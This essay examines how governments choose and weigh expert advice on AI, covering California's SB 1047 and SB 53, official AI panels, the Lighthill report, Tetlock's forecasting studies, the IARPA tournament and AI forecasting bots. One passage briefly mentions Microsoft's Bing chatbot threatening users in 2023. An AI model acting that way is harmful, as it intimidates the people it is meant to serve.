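The table makes this second reading look weaker, because most of the recommendations that became law were already in Wiener's SB 1047, including published safety plans, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. The group's clearest addition was letting members of the public report incidents. Legislators often rejected the group's advice when industry opposed it. The group had called outside assessment essential, but legislators removed audits to meet opponents' objections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

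The experts most likely had no effect on the veto and a moderate effect on what followed. Their report gave Newsom and Senator Wiener a text that both could cite, which made it easier for them to agree on the least contested parts of the old bill. This was useful, but it depended on the group leaders' standing and independence from Wiener, and hardly at all on their ability to forecast AI. Newsom might have signed a light disclosure law even without the report.

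### Predictions that nobody scored

Both sides made predictions during the fight over SB 1047. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Li and LeCun expected serious harm to open-source AI. Supporters feared that, without rules, powerful models would help people cause catastrophes. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, made the more modest forecast that other states would copy the bill or do something similar in their next legislative session, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

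| Prediction | Could anyone score it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and companies would leave California | Only if SB 1047 had become law | Unknown |
| Developers would release fewer open models | Only if SB 1047 had become law | Unknown |
| AI would help people to cause a catastrophe | No, without a date or a probability | Open |
| Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones (Newsom) | No, without a date and a test of danger | Open |
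| Other states would take up similar bills in the next session (Rice) | Yes | Correct |

By June 2025 legislators in Illinois and New York were considering similar bills, so Rice was right. Nobody seems to have gone back to score any of these claims. Only Rice's was easy to score, and it was about legislators, not AI.

The main predictions of SB 1047's opponents were about what would happen if the bill became law, so nobody could test them after Newsom vetoed it. This is part of the reason politicians who act on a warning rarely learn whether it was sound. When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, his staff repeated the figure of 32 out of 50 leading AI companies. They probably copied it without counting again, since the number was identical, but even a new count would not show what SB 1047 would have done, because it never took effect.

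Newsom could have avoided this problem by asking experts on both sides to forecast what would happen if he signed the bill and if he vetoed it. He could later have scored the forecasts for whichever option he chose. For example, he could have asked whether, within a year of a veto, a leading developer would say it could no longer rule out its model giving serious help with biological weapons. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 eight months after Newsom's veto.

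Anthropic itself made a forecast of this kind in February 2025, when it wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. It introduced them three months later. As with Amodei's 2023 warning, though, the company helped judge whether its own forecast was right.

SB 53 will make questions like these easier to settle. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. A legislator could now ask the working group's members and their critics to forecast how many incidents the first summary will include, then compare every forecast with the published count. That count will depend partly on what companies choose to report, since the law defines such incidents narrowly.

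### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was part of a wider argument. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Li and Bommasani, argued in an article that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. By that standard, a chatbot repeating what is in a library book would not count as evidence for a new law.

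Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. A lack of past accidents is little reassurance either, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Casper and colleagues also noted that tobacco companies spent years calling for more research while people died of smoking.

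Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to document risks. They accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. By this test, Newsom had a reasonable argument against SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models but a poor one against its audits and incident reports. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules.

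Casper and colleagues' case has weak points. They set a letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and asked readers to guess which was which. The two sound alike, but people who sincerely want better evidence would use similar words. Casper and colleagues also called the cost of some process rules practically negligible without measuring it, so opponents could reasonably ask them for evidence too.

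They had a stronger complaint about disclosure, because five of the seventeen researchers, including Li, had ties to AI companies that their article did not mention. A policymaker who knew this might have read their call for caution differently. The group has since published a revised version that lists such ties, and has acknowledged that industries have used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing.

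The two camps now want many of the same things, including disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside testing, which appear in both the California report and Casper and colleagues' list of 15 goals. They still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or release. Such restrictions were the part of SB 1047 that did not survive.

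Neither camp proposed checking how well experts predict. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". That objection is fair for estimates of human extinction, but not for narrower forecasts, which would produce such data if someone collected them. Bommasani and colleagues treated prediction as evidence but offered no way to decide whose predictions deserve weight.

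## Official expert reports on AI, from 1973 to the UN panel

Governments were asking eminent scientists to assess AI half a century before Newsom did. In the best-known early case, the scientist made predictions about the next 25 years, and enough time has passed to check them.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research. Its chairman wanted an independent view from outside the field and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey with other scientists' replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill had scientific standing but no expertise in AI. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy noted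 in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain. He saw little future for the general work on robots, problem-solving and language that researchers hoped would connect the two. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and doubted that versatile translation programs would ever be commercially valuable. He agreed with those who thought no general system would learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000. He also expected AI to split into separate specialities.

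British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and the next big programme followed a review in 1982. One of Lighthill's forecasts was that general AI research would lose prestige and then money, and he helped bring that about.

By 1997, when Lighthill's 25 years ran out, his record was mixed. Banks were using LeCun's neural networks to read handwritten cheques, but nobody had built a general system. The AI scientists who wrote to him had done much worse. Some thought an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines cleverer than people by 2000. Today's language models translate commercially and learn from enormous amounts of general text, but they fall outside his forecast, because he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. He was stricter than his successors about comparing the field's past predictions with its results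 before believing new ones.

### Three panels and their rules

Three official bodies now assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, grew out of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The European Union has a scientific panel, established under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI.

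| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints** | Britain chose the chair; 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2025 edition | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission |
| **Size and term** | 96 experts (2025 edition) | 40 members, three years | 60 members, two years, renewable |
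| **Criteria for members** | Nomination, for the advisers | "Outstanding expertise", a view across disciplines, balance of regions and sexes | A PhD or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact", balance of countries and sexes |
| **Conflicts of interest** | The writers, not governments or companies, control the text | Members disclose their interests | Members may not work for AI providers, and the Commission publishes their declarations |
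| **Published so far** | Interim report in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026 | Members' details, but no opinions listed by November 2026 |
| **Is forecasting accuracy a criterion?** | No | No | No, but forecasting counts as a field of expertise |

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The summit had given Bengio a mandate but no law to work under, so his selection rules are much less detailed than the EU's. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025) calls the 2025 edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He helped write that edition and later led the writing of California's report.

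Bommasani explains that the writers do not require peer review, but judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it describes its methods, limits and opposing views. These are sensible tests of a paper, but they do not include whether its author's earlier predictions came true.

The International AI Safety Report mostly expresses uncertainty by describing disagreement among experts. The 2025 edition reported that experts variously expected AI to advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, which no outcome could prove wrong. It also projected that, if trends continued, some companies would be training models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. That projection can be checked, but companies now rarely publish such figures, so a checker would have to rely on outside estimates.

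The 2026 edition went further by including the pilot study in which AI forecasting specialists and superforecasters estimated the chance of a great speed-up. Those estimates can eventually be checked against what happens, but Bengio and his co-writers did not give their own.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026, over US objections. The Secretary-General had chosen them after an open call, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Bengio leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

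Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Members promise not to take instructions from any government. The Assembly did not bar people with jobs at AI companies, and one member, Silvio Savarese, has led AI research at the software company Salesforce. Ukraine worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

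The UN panel's members wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months. They describe it as a broad consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. They name seven subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and how much it could help people deliberately cause a pandemic. Admitting this is honest and useful, but it gives later readers no forecasts to score on those subjects.

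The panel's own outlook for AI fills less than a page and gives no dates. In the "short term" it expects larger models, wide use of reasoning models and early AI agents doing real tasks. In the "medium term" it expects coordinated networks of agents and closer links between AI and robots, and in the "long term" agents that improve themselves. Some of the short-term developments had already happened, since the panel describes AI coding agents as widely used. Self-improving agents may not be far off either, if AI did complete a quarter of Anthropic's research and development the following month.

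The panel could have been more exact with little extra work. It cites research showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and says that if this continues, agents will "soon" manage tasks that take programmers days or weeks. If the leading systems could do an eight-hour task in July 2026, on that trend they would manage a 40-hour task about 2.3 doublings later. That is 9 to 16 months, or between April and November 2027. Readers could check those dates, and the panel could have added how likely it thought the trend was to hold.

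The report's numerical forecasts come from other people. The panel says that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten or more, from a productivity gain of under 1% over a decade to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey in which the median economist gave a figure of 1.2% a year for US productivity around 2030. The panel describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. Official statistics can be used to score only the second version, because they measure how fast productivity grew but not how much of the growth AI caused.

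The panel also notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad much earlier than many experts had predicted. It does not name those experts or say whether anyone's forecast was close. That information would have helped policymakers begin to judge whose forecasts to trust.

Officials soon presented the report as something a government could not ignore. UN News (2026) reported that Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said the realities it describes were now "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Verified" is too strong, since the General Assembly asked the panel to summarise and analyse existing research. But Gill was describing how accountability cover can also work against ministers. Following an eminent panel protects them from blame, but ignoring one makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

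Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, says the panel plans shorter briefs on particular subjects and that its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the most detailed selection rules of the three. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One of these, evaluating AI models, includes "forecasting of AI capabilities and risks". Someone could therefore join the panel as a forecasting expert on the basis of publications about forecasting, whether or not their forecasts had been accurate.

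The regulation also requires members to be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", which is the closest any of the rules comes to an accuracy requirement. The Commission did not say how it would test applicants' accuracy. Applicants sent a statement of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests, and could add a letter from a public authority vouching for their expertise.

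The Commission examined applicants' interests much more thoroughly. Members cannot work for a company that provides AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Applicants had to list relevant jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years, and relevant circumstances of their spouses, parents and children. The Commission rejected applicants who submitted incomplete forms, and it can dismiss members who later break the rules.

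The panel's power that most resembles forecasting is the "qualified alert", a warning to the EU's AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the Union. More than half the members must vote for it. An alert concerns a particular model, so outsiders could judge it more easily than a paragraph about long-term trends. They would still face the difficulty that followed Newsom's veto, because if the AI Office acts on a warning and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the danger was real.

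So far there is little to judge the panel by. The European Commission says that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about self-improving AI and incidents in which people lost control of AI models. A month later, the Commission's page for the panel listed no opinions or recommendations. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish them promptly, except where that would reveal confidential business information or harm other protected interests, so the panel may have given advice that outsiders can't see.

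Bengio is also a member of the EU panel. At least four other members of the UN panel and at least two other members of the EU panel contributed to the 2025 safety report, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition for several of its claims. If all three bodies give the same warning, a legislator should count it as much less than three independent opinions.

### The case for choosing by credentials

These panels mostly describe the present, which does not require good forecasters. The UN panel reports, for example, that machine translation of Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Finding that mistake takes knowledge of Tigrinya, not forecasting skill. The EU panel will likewise spend much of its time on how to test and classify existing models.

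This is the strongest argument for credentials, and it justifies choosing most of the members by them. It does not justify relying on credentials for the passages about the future, which gain authority from the rest of the report. Governments still need those passages. The UN panel itself says that policymakers need evidence for their decisions, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists. The 2026 safety report suggests letting domain experts describe the present and getting the probabilities from people who forecast regularly.

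Panels also need governments to accept them. When the UN panel was appointed, the British government said people would use its reports only if they trusted its independence, rigour and range of perspectives. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. If the UN had chosen members by forecasting scores, most would probably have come from the few rich countries where forecasting tournaments recruit, and many governments would have had little reason to listen to them.

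The UN already weighs expertise against nationality and sex when it chooses panel members, and could weigh a forecasting record in the same way. Balancing by nationality also has a drawback, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters but only two of the panel's 40 seats. Balance did not win over the American government either. It may have mattered more to the countries that the panel is mainly meant to help, and for them no forecasting score could replace a member from their own region.

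An official can also confirm a degree or a list of publications in minutes on the day of the appointment, while a forecast about 2030 can't be checked for years. But the EU already asks candidates about jobs and grants from five years ago, and predictions they published then would be no harder to list. The Commission could have added a page to its form asking for them.

The main weakness of such a page is that candidates would choose which predictions to mention. Like the students who happened to see four correct coin-toss predictions in a row, officials would see the successes without knowing how many other predictions had failed. Asking every applicant to forecast the same questions would solve this, but the outcomes would be known too late for the first appointment.

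Another reason is that few AI researchers have a forecasting record. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who is on the EU panel, does have one. He published forecasts of AI progress in 2016 and reviewed them publicly a year later. But requiring every member to have a scored record would have excluded nearly all the people who understand how the models work, and the UN could not have filled 40 seats.

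That is a good reason not to require a record in 2026, but not for panels to leave their members without one in 2028. Members of the EU panel serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so it could ask for forecasts at the start and check the results before deciding on renewal. A joint report cannot give members individual records because it doesn't show what each of them believed. Bengio has led or co-led four official reports since 2024, and none of them gives legislators a probability of his own.

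### A proposal for scientific consensus

Bommasani wants AI researchers to do more for policymakers than summarise evidence. He thinks nobody has a proper way to find out what the field as a whole agrees on, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should provide one. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024. He wrote before the UN panel took shape, and doubted that it would survive the Trump administration's hostility.

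His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, for example, and "very likely" at least 90%. Anyone can later check whether at least two-thirds of the "likely" statements came true. Neither the safety report nor the UN panel's report uses such a scale, although experts can use one without being forecasters.

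Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start small, with a working group, a special paper track, and debates with surveys before and after. He would begin with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which safety tests count as the state of the art and whether the computing power used in training is a good guide to a model's risk, which is the premise of California's 10²⁶ threshold.

He expects two objections. Some researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers. Others will say that the field is too divided. He answers that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about the distant future can still agree on what to measure now. This answer is convincing because the questions he chose are mostly about the present.

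Consensus is less suited to forecasts. Critics of the IPCC argue that authors who must agree tend to leave out extreme possibilities. Bommasani accepts the point and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He also admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry money, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

Expert consensus on AI has a mixed record. By Lighthill's account, most researchers in 1972 doubted that general learning systems would arrive before 2000, and they were right, unlike some eminent enthusiasts. Before the 2025 Olympiad, many experts were too cautious in their forecasts. An official in either year would have wanted to know how opinion varied across the field and which researchers had been right before. The surveys in Bommasani's plan could show both if NeurIPS asked for probabilities on questions that would be settled within a year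 or two and kept each researcher's answers.

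## The US intelligence forecasting tournament and its successors

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, began asking experts on politics and economics for probabilities and scoring their answers once the outcomes were known. NeurIPS could do the same with AI researchers. A US intelligence research agency later paid for a much larger test of Tetlock's approach. The results are the best evidence on what a government could gain from a scored advisory panel, a standing group of advisers who give numerical forecasts that someone later scores and can use to weight their advice.

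### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. More than half had doctorates, and they averaged about 12 years of relevant experience. He promised them anonymity. By 2003 they had answered roughly 27,000 questions, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

For most of the questions, experts gave a probability to each of three possible futures. A country's government spending, for example, might stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it. The average expert did about as well as someone who knew nothing and gave each possibility a one-third chance every time.

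Simple rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent trend, did better than human forecasters. Statistical models that used more data beat both.

Tetlock's findings on expertise resemble Armstrong's curve, in which accuracy rises with a little expertise and then levels off. Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did much worse than the experts. But experts forecasting in their own speciality did barely better than experts from other fields who followed the news. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

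The experts whom journalists consulted most forecast worse and were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to their style of thinking, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes forecast better, but producers who want a clear, confident guest will tend to choose hedgehogs, who are easier to quote. The students in Price and Stone's experiments likewise preferred the overconfident adviser. Tetlock's finding was a tendency across a few hundred experts, so a legislator can't infer from it that a particular famous witness is wrong.

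Tetlock later complained that people remembered only the comparison with guessing, and overlooked that some experts were consistently better than others and that accuracy depended on how far ahead they looked. Experts beat guessing on questions about the next year, but their accuracy fell towards that of guessing over three to five years. Expertise may also matter more for some subjects than for others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compared forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 with what happened up to 25 years later. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Nuclear proliferation is the closer of the two to AI, since it involves the spread of a dangerous technology.

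### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies, which wrongly told the government in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In 2011 IARPA started a tournament to find out how to get better probabilities from groups of people. Five teams led by university researchers competed. Each team had to submit a probability for every open question every morning, and IARPA scored the teams on the same questions with a version of the Brier score.

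Over four years, IARPA asked nearly 500 questions of the kind analysts deal with, such as whether a leader would lose office or a currency would fall below a certain level by a given date. Most of the questions closed within a year. IARPA's target was to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They signed up thousands of volunteers instead of hiring experts on world affairs. Each volunteer received a $250 gift certificate for a year's work, and the team ran randomised experiments to see what improved the volunteers' forecasts.

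A tutorial of about an hour taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened before) and to watch for common biases. It improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and the gain lasted all year. Working in teams helped more. In the first year, people who could discuss questions online in groups were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

Selecting the best forecasters mattered most. After each year the researchers took the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. About 60 of some 2,800 people qualified the first time. If they had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have dropped back towards the average in the second year, but it improved. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. They were more accurate 300 days before a question closed than ordinary forecasters were 100 days before.

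Finally, the researchers combined everyone's answers. They gave more weight to people with better records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. For a combined probability p, the adjusted figure is

pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1 that the researchers chose by looking at past questions. It may seem odd to make a forecast more extreme than what people actually said. But suppose two forecasters begin at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, (7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3), and arrive at about 84%, which is what the formula gives when a is 2. If both had read the same newspaper article, 70% would be right and the adjustment would do harm. This is Goldman's point about counting heads, turned into a procedure.

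Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It also beat the other university teams by so much that IARPA dropped them after two years.

These figures measure improvement over IARPA's benchmark, a simple average of forecasts from untrained people, so they are larger than they would be against a strong competitor. The questions were also short-term by design. Tetlock's earlier study gives some reason to doubt that anyone, including superforecasters, would do nearly as well on a question about 2035. Within those limits, the tournament established that forecasting skill exists and persists, and that an agency can identify skilled forecasters in about a year by scoring their forecasts.

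### Did amateurs beat analysts who had secrets?

The most famous claim about the tournament is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, made the claim public in 2013 and attributed it to a participant in the project. Others have repeated it in various forms. For instance, *Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* says that teams of skilled volunteers outperformed the analysts "by sizable margins".

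In a 2015 paper, Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market for the same questions. The market was a classified website where cleared employees used play money to trade contracts on future events. A contract's price, between 0 and 100, can be read as the traders' collective estimate of the probability that the event will happen. The project's best method clearly outperformed the market.

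Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this evidence in 2022 and found that it did not support the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts. The winner was the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts, not the superforecasters themselves. The analysts had only a prediction market with few traders. The project had also run a market among its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. So a good part of the gap came from how each side combined its forecasts.

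The remaining result is still awkward for the agencies, because volunteers using public sources tied with people who had security clearances. But the questions were unclassified and mostly about events that newspapers cover, where classified information probably helps least. The analysts were also volunteers, trading in spare moments, and nobody had picked them for accuracy. IARPA did not run a fair test, which would have given the agencies' best forecasters the same training, teams and formula, plus access to classified information.

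The market's results also don't show how accurate ordinary intelligence reports are. In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner had analysts read reports and estimate the probabilities that the wording implied, and found that the prediction market was more accurate. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, replied that it was too soon to tell which was more accurate. One difficulty is that a reader who turns "a serious possibility" into 40% may be adding an error that the writer did not make.

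Mandel had already used a cleaner method in a 2014 study with Alan Barnes, a former intelligence manager. They analysed 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts attached numbers to their judgements. The forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not, and the analysts were, if anything, underconfident. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, which goes against Armstrong's flat curve. Many of the questions may have been easy, and superforecasters did not answer them. Still, the study shows that credentialed officials can be good forecasters, though someone has to score their forecasts to know whether they are.

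### Why the agencies did not adopt it

In 2003, before the tournament began, the Pentagon's research agency planned a prediction market on events in the Middle East. Members of Congress were appalled that people would bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon dropped the plan within days. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, partly blames the plan's defenders, who insisted that forecasters had to risk real money. In an experiment he ran in 2003 on American football games, markets using play money predicted the winners as accurately as markets using cash.

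The US intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market for about ten years, until 2020, but it never became part of the reports that go to policymakers. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) interviewed national security professionals to find out why. The main barriers they report are bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge about what forecasting platforms can do.

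Better publicity could fix the lack of knowledge, but bureaucratic politics is harder to fix. An agency's written assessment goes through several rounds of review before it becomes the agency's view. If a prediction market of junior staff produces a different number, either the assessment looks wrong or the market looks useless, and the people who wrote the assessment decide which of the two forecasts a minister sees.

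The lack of interest in probabilities matters most here, because someone who does not want a probability will not ask how good the adviser's earlier ones were. For example, in 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from around 40% to 95%. Obama said afterwards that such numbers disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information, and he treated the matter as a coin flip. His complaint was reasonable, since he could not tell whose estimate deserved more weight. A record of each adviser's past estimates would have helped him judge.

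Interviews are limited evidence because people who worked with a failed project may prefer to blame politics or ignorance rather than the product. The market's traders could have been giving accurate answers to questions that no policymaker was asking. In June 2026, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a similar criticism of the whole field, saying that researchers tend to start from the academic literature when they should start from what policymakers want to know.

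In April 2020 the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting site for its own officials. A year later *The Economist* reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts there. About 200 of them were regular forecasters. Unlike the American efforts, Cosmic Bazaar uses only public information, so people can take part without access to a secret network, and it belongs to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, rather than to an agency that competes with others. These differences fit Samotin and colleagues' account, although one contrasting case can't prove it. The government has said little in public about how accurate the forecasts are or whether a minister has ever changed course because of them, so Cosmic Bazaar shows that a civil service can run a scored forecasting system, but not whether officials act on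 the forecasts.

Americans kept asking for something similar. In December 2024, nearly ten years after the tournament ended, the Federation of American Scientists' memo *Collaborative Intelligence* urged the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies to take up crowd forecasting. It quotes Jason Matheny, who ran IARPA before he moved to the research organisation RAND, on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The wars cost trillions of dollars, and he estimated that one percentage point more accuracy about such decisions would be worth tens of billions.

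### Experts' reasons for avoiding numbers

Officials do not ask for probabilities, and eminent experts seldom volunteer them. Tetlock gave a reason at a conference in June 2026, saying that when high-status forecasters compete against people of lower status, "The best they can do is tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Nobody would be surprised if a Turing Award winner forecast better than a retired pharmacist, but a loss to the pharmacist would be news.

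Even experts who are good at forecasting have reason to avoid tournaments. Suppose a professor has a 70% chance of beating a pharmacist over a year of questions. The professor gains nothing by winning and would lose some reputation by losing, so it is better to stay out. The pharmacist has the opposite incentive. Tournaments will therefore attract mostly people who have no reputation to protect, which may be a large part of why the experts governments appoint have no track record. The lack of a track record need not mean that these experts would forecast badly.

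Vague wording gives experts the same protection without their having to refuse. Tetlock's example was "a distinct possibility", which a reader may take to mean anything from 20% to 80%. An expert who uses the phrase can claim to have warned of the event if it happens, or to have only called it possible if it doesn't. Since 2015, US intelligence analysts have worked under a directive that assigns probability ranges to such words, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80%. Witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings had no such rule.

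Tetlock promised anonymity in the 1980s, and 284 professionals agreed to let him score their forecasts. But anonymous scores don't help a senator choose between two named witnesses. If every member of a panel such as the EU's had to make forecasts, each would be compared with other eminent people rather than with hobbyists. Some candidates might then decline the appointment, but no government has tried this, so it is hard to say how many.

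Even good forecasts from willing people may go unused because no one is ready to act on them. In *Powerless Predictions*, written in spring 2025, Leicht asks why detailed predictions of AI progress, such as *AI 2027*, have had so little effect on policy. He blames advocates, particularly those worried about AI safety. He argues that some people forecast and others lobby, but almost nobody works out what the forecasts mean for political strategy. AI policy moves in short windows, for example just after the first serious misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. An organisation that has not prepared its proposals and allies by then will lose the opportunity to one that has.

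In his examples from 2023 and 2024, advocates of safety rules did not foresee that growing economic stakes would turn governments against them, that allying with one party would put their gains at risk when the other took power, or that laws based on computing power would look less and less precise. He thinks the last of these contributed to the veto of SB 1047. He proposes that each organisation bet on one narrow prediction, such as job losses coming before catastrophic misuse, and build its staff and alliances around it.

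Leicht and Samotin's team describe opposite ends of the same problem. Leicht is right that a probability has no effect until someone ties a decision to it. The problem with his remedy is that an organisation that has staked its existence on one prediction has a strong reason to keep believing it, so by Goldman's test of interests and biases a legislator should trust its forecasts less. Leicht accepts the risk that some organisations will fail but does not discuss this bias. He also assumes that the AI forecasters were broadly right, without scoring any of them.

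### AI systems that forecast as well as people

Forecasts used to be expensive, which gave policymakers one excuse for ignoring them. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars for one problem. Scott Alexander, a blogger who also worked on *AI 2027*, tried an AI forecasting service in the summer of 2026 and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several copies of itself to do research, cited 212 sources and answered 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and the question will not close until 2040.

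Two organisations have run larger comparisons. Since 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus has matched a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their forecasting records, against a team of the season's ten best AI bots. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A score of zero means a tie. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the right answer on a question where the professionals gave it 70%.

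| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Gap larger than chance would explain? | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 70% |

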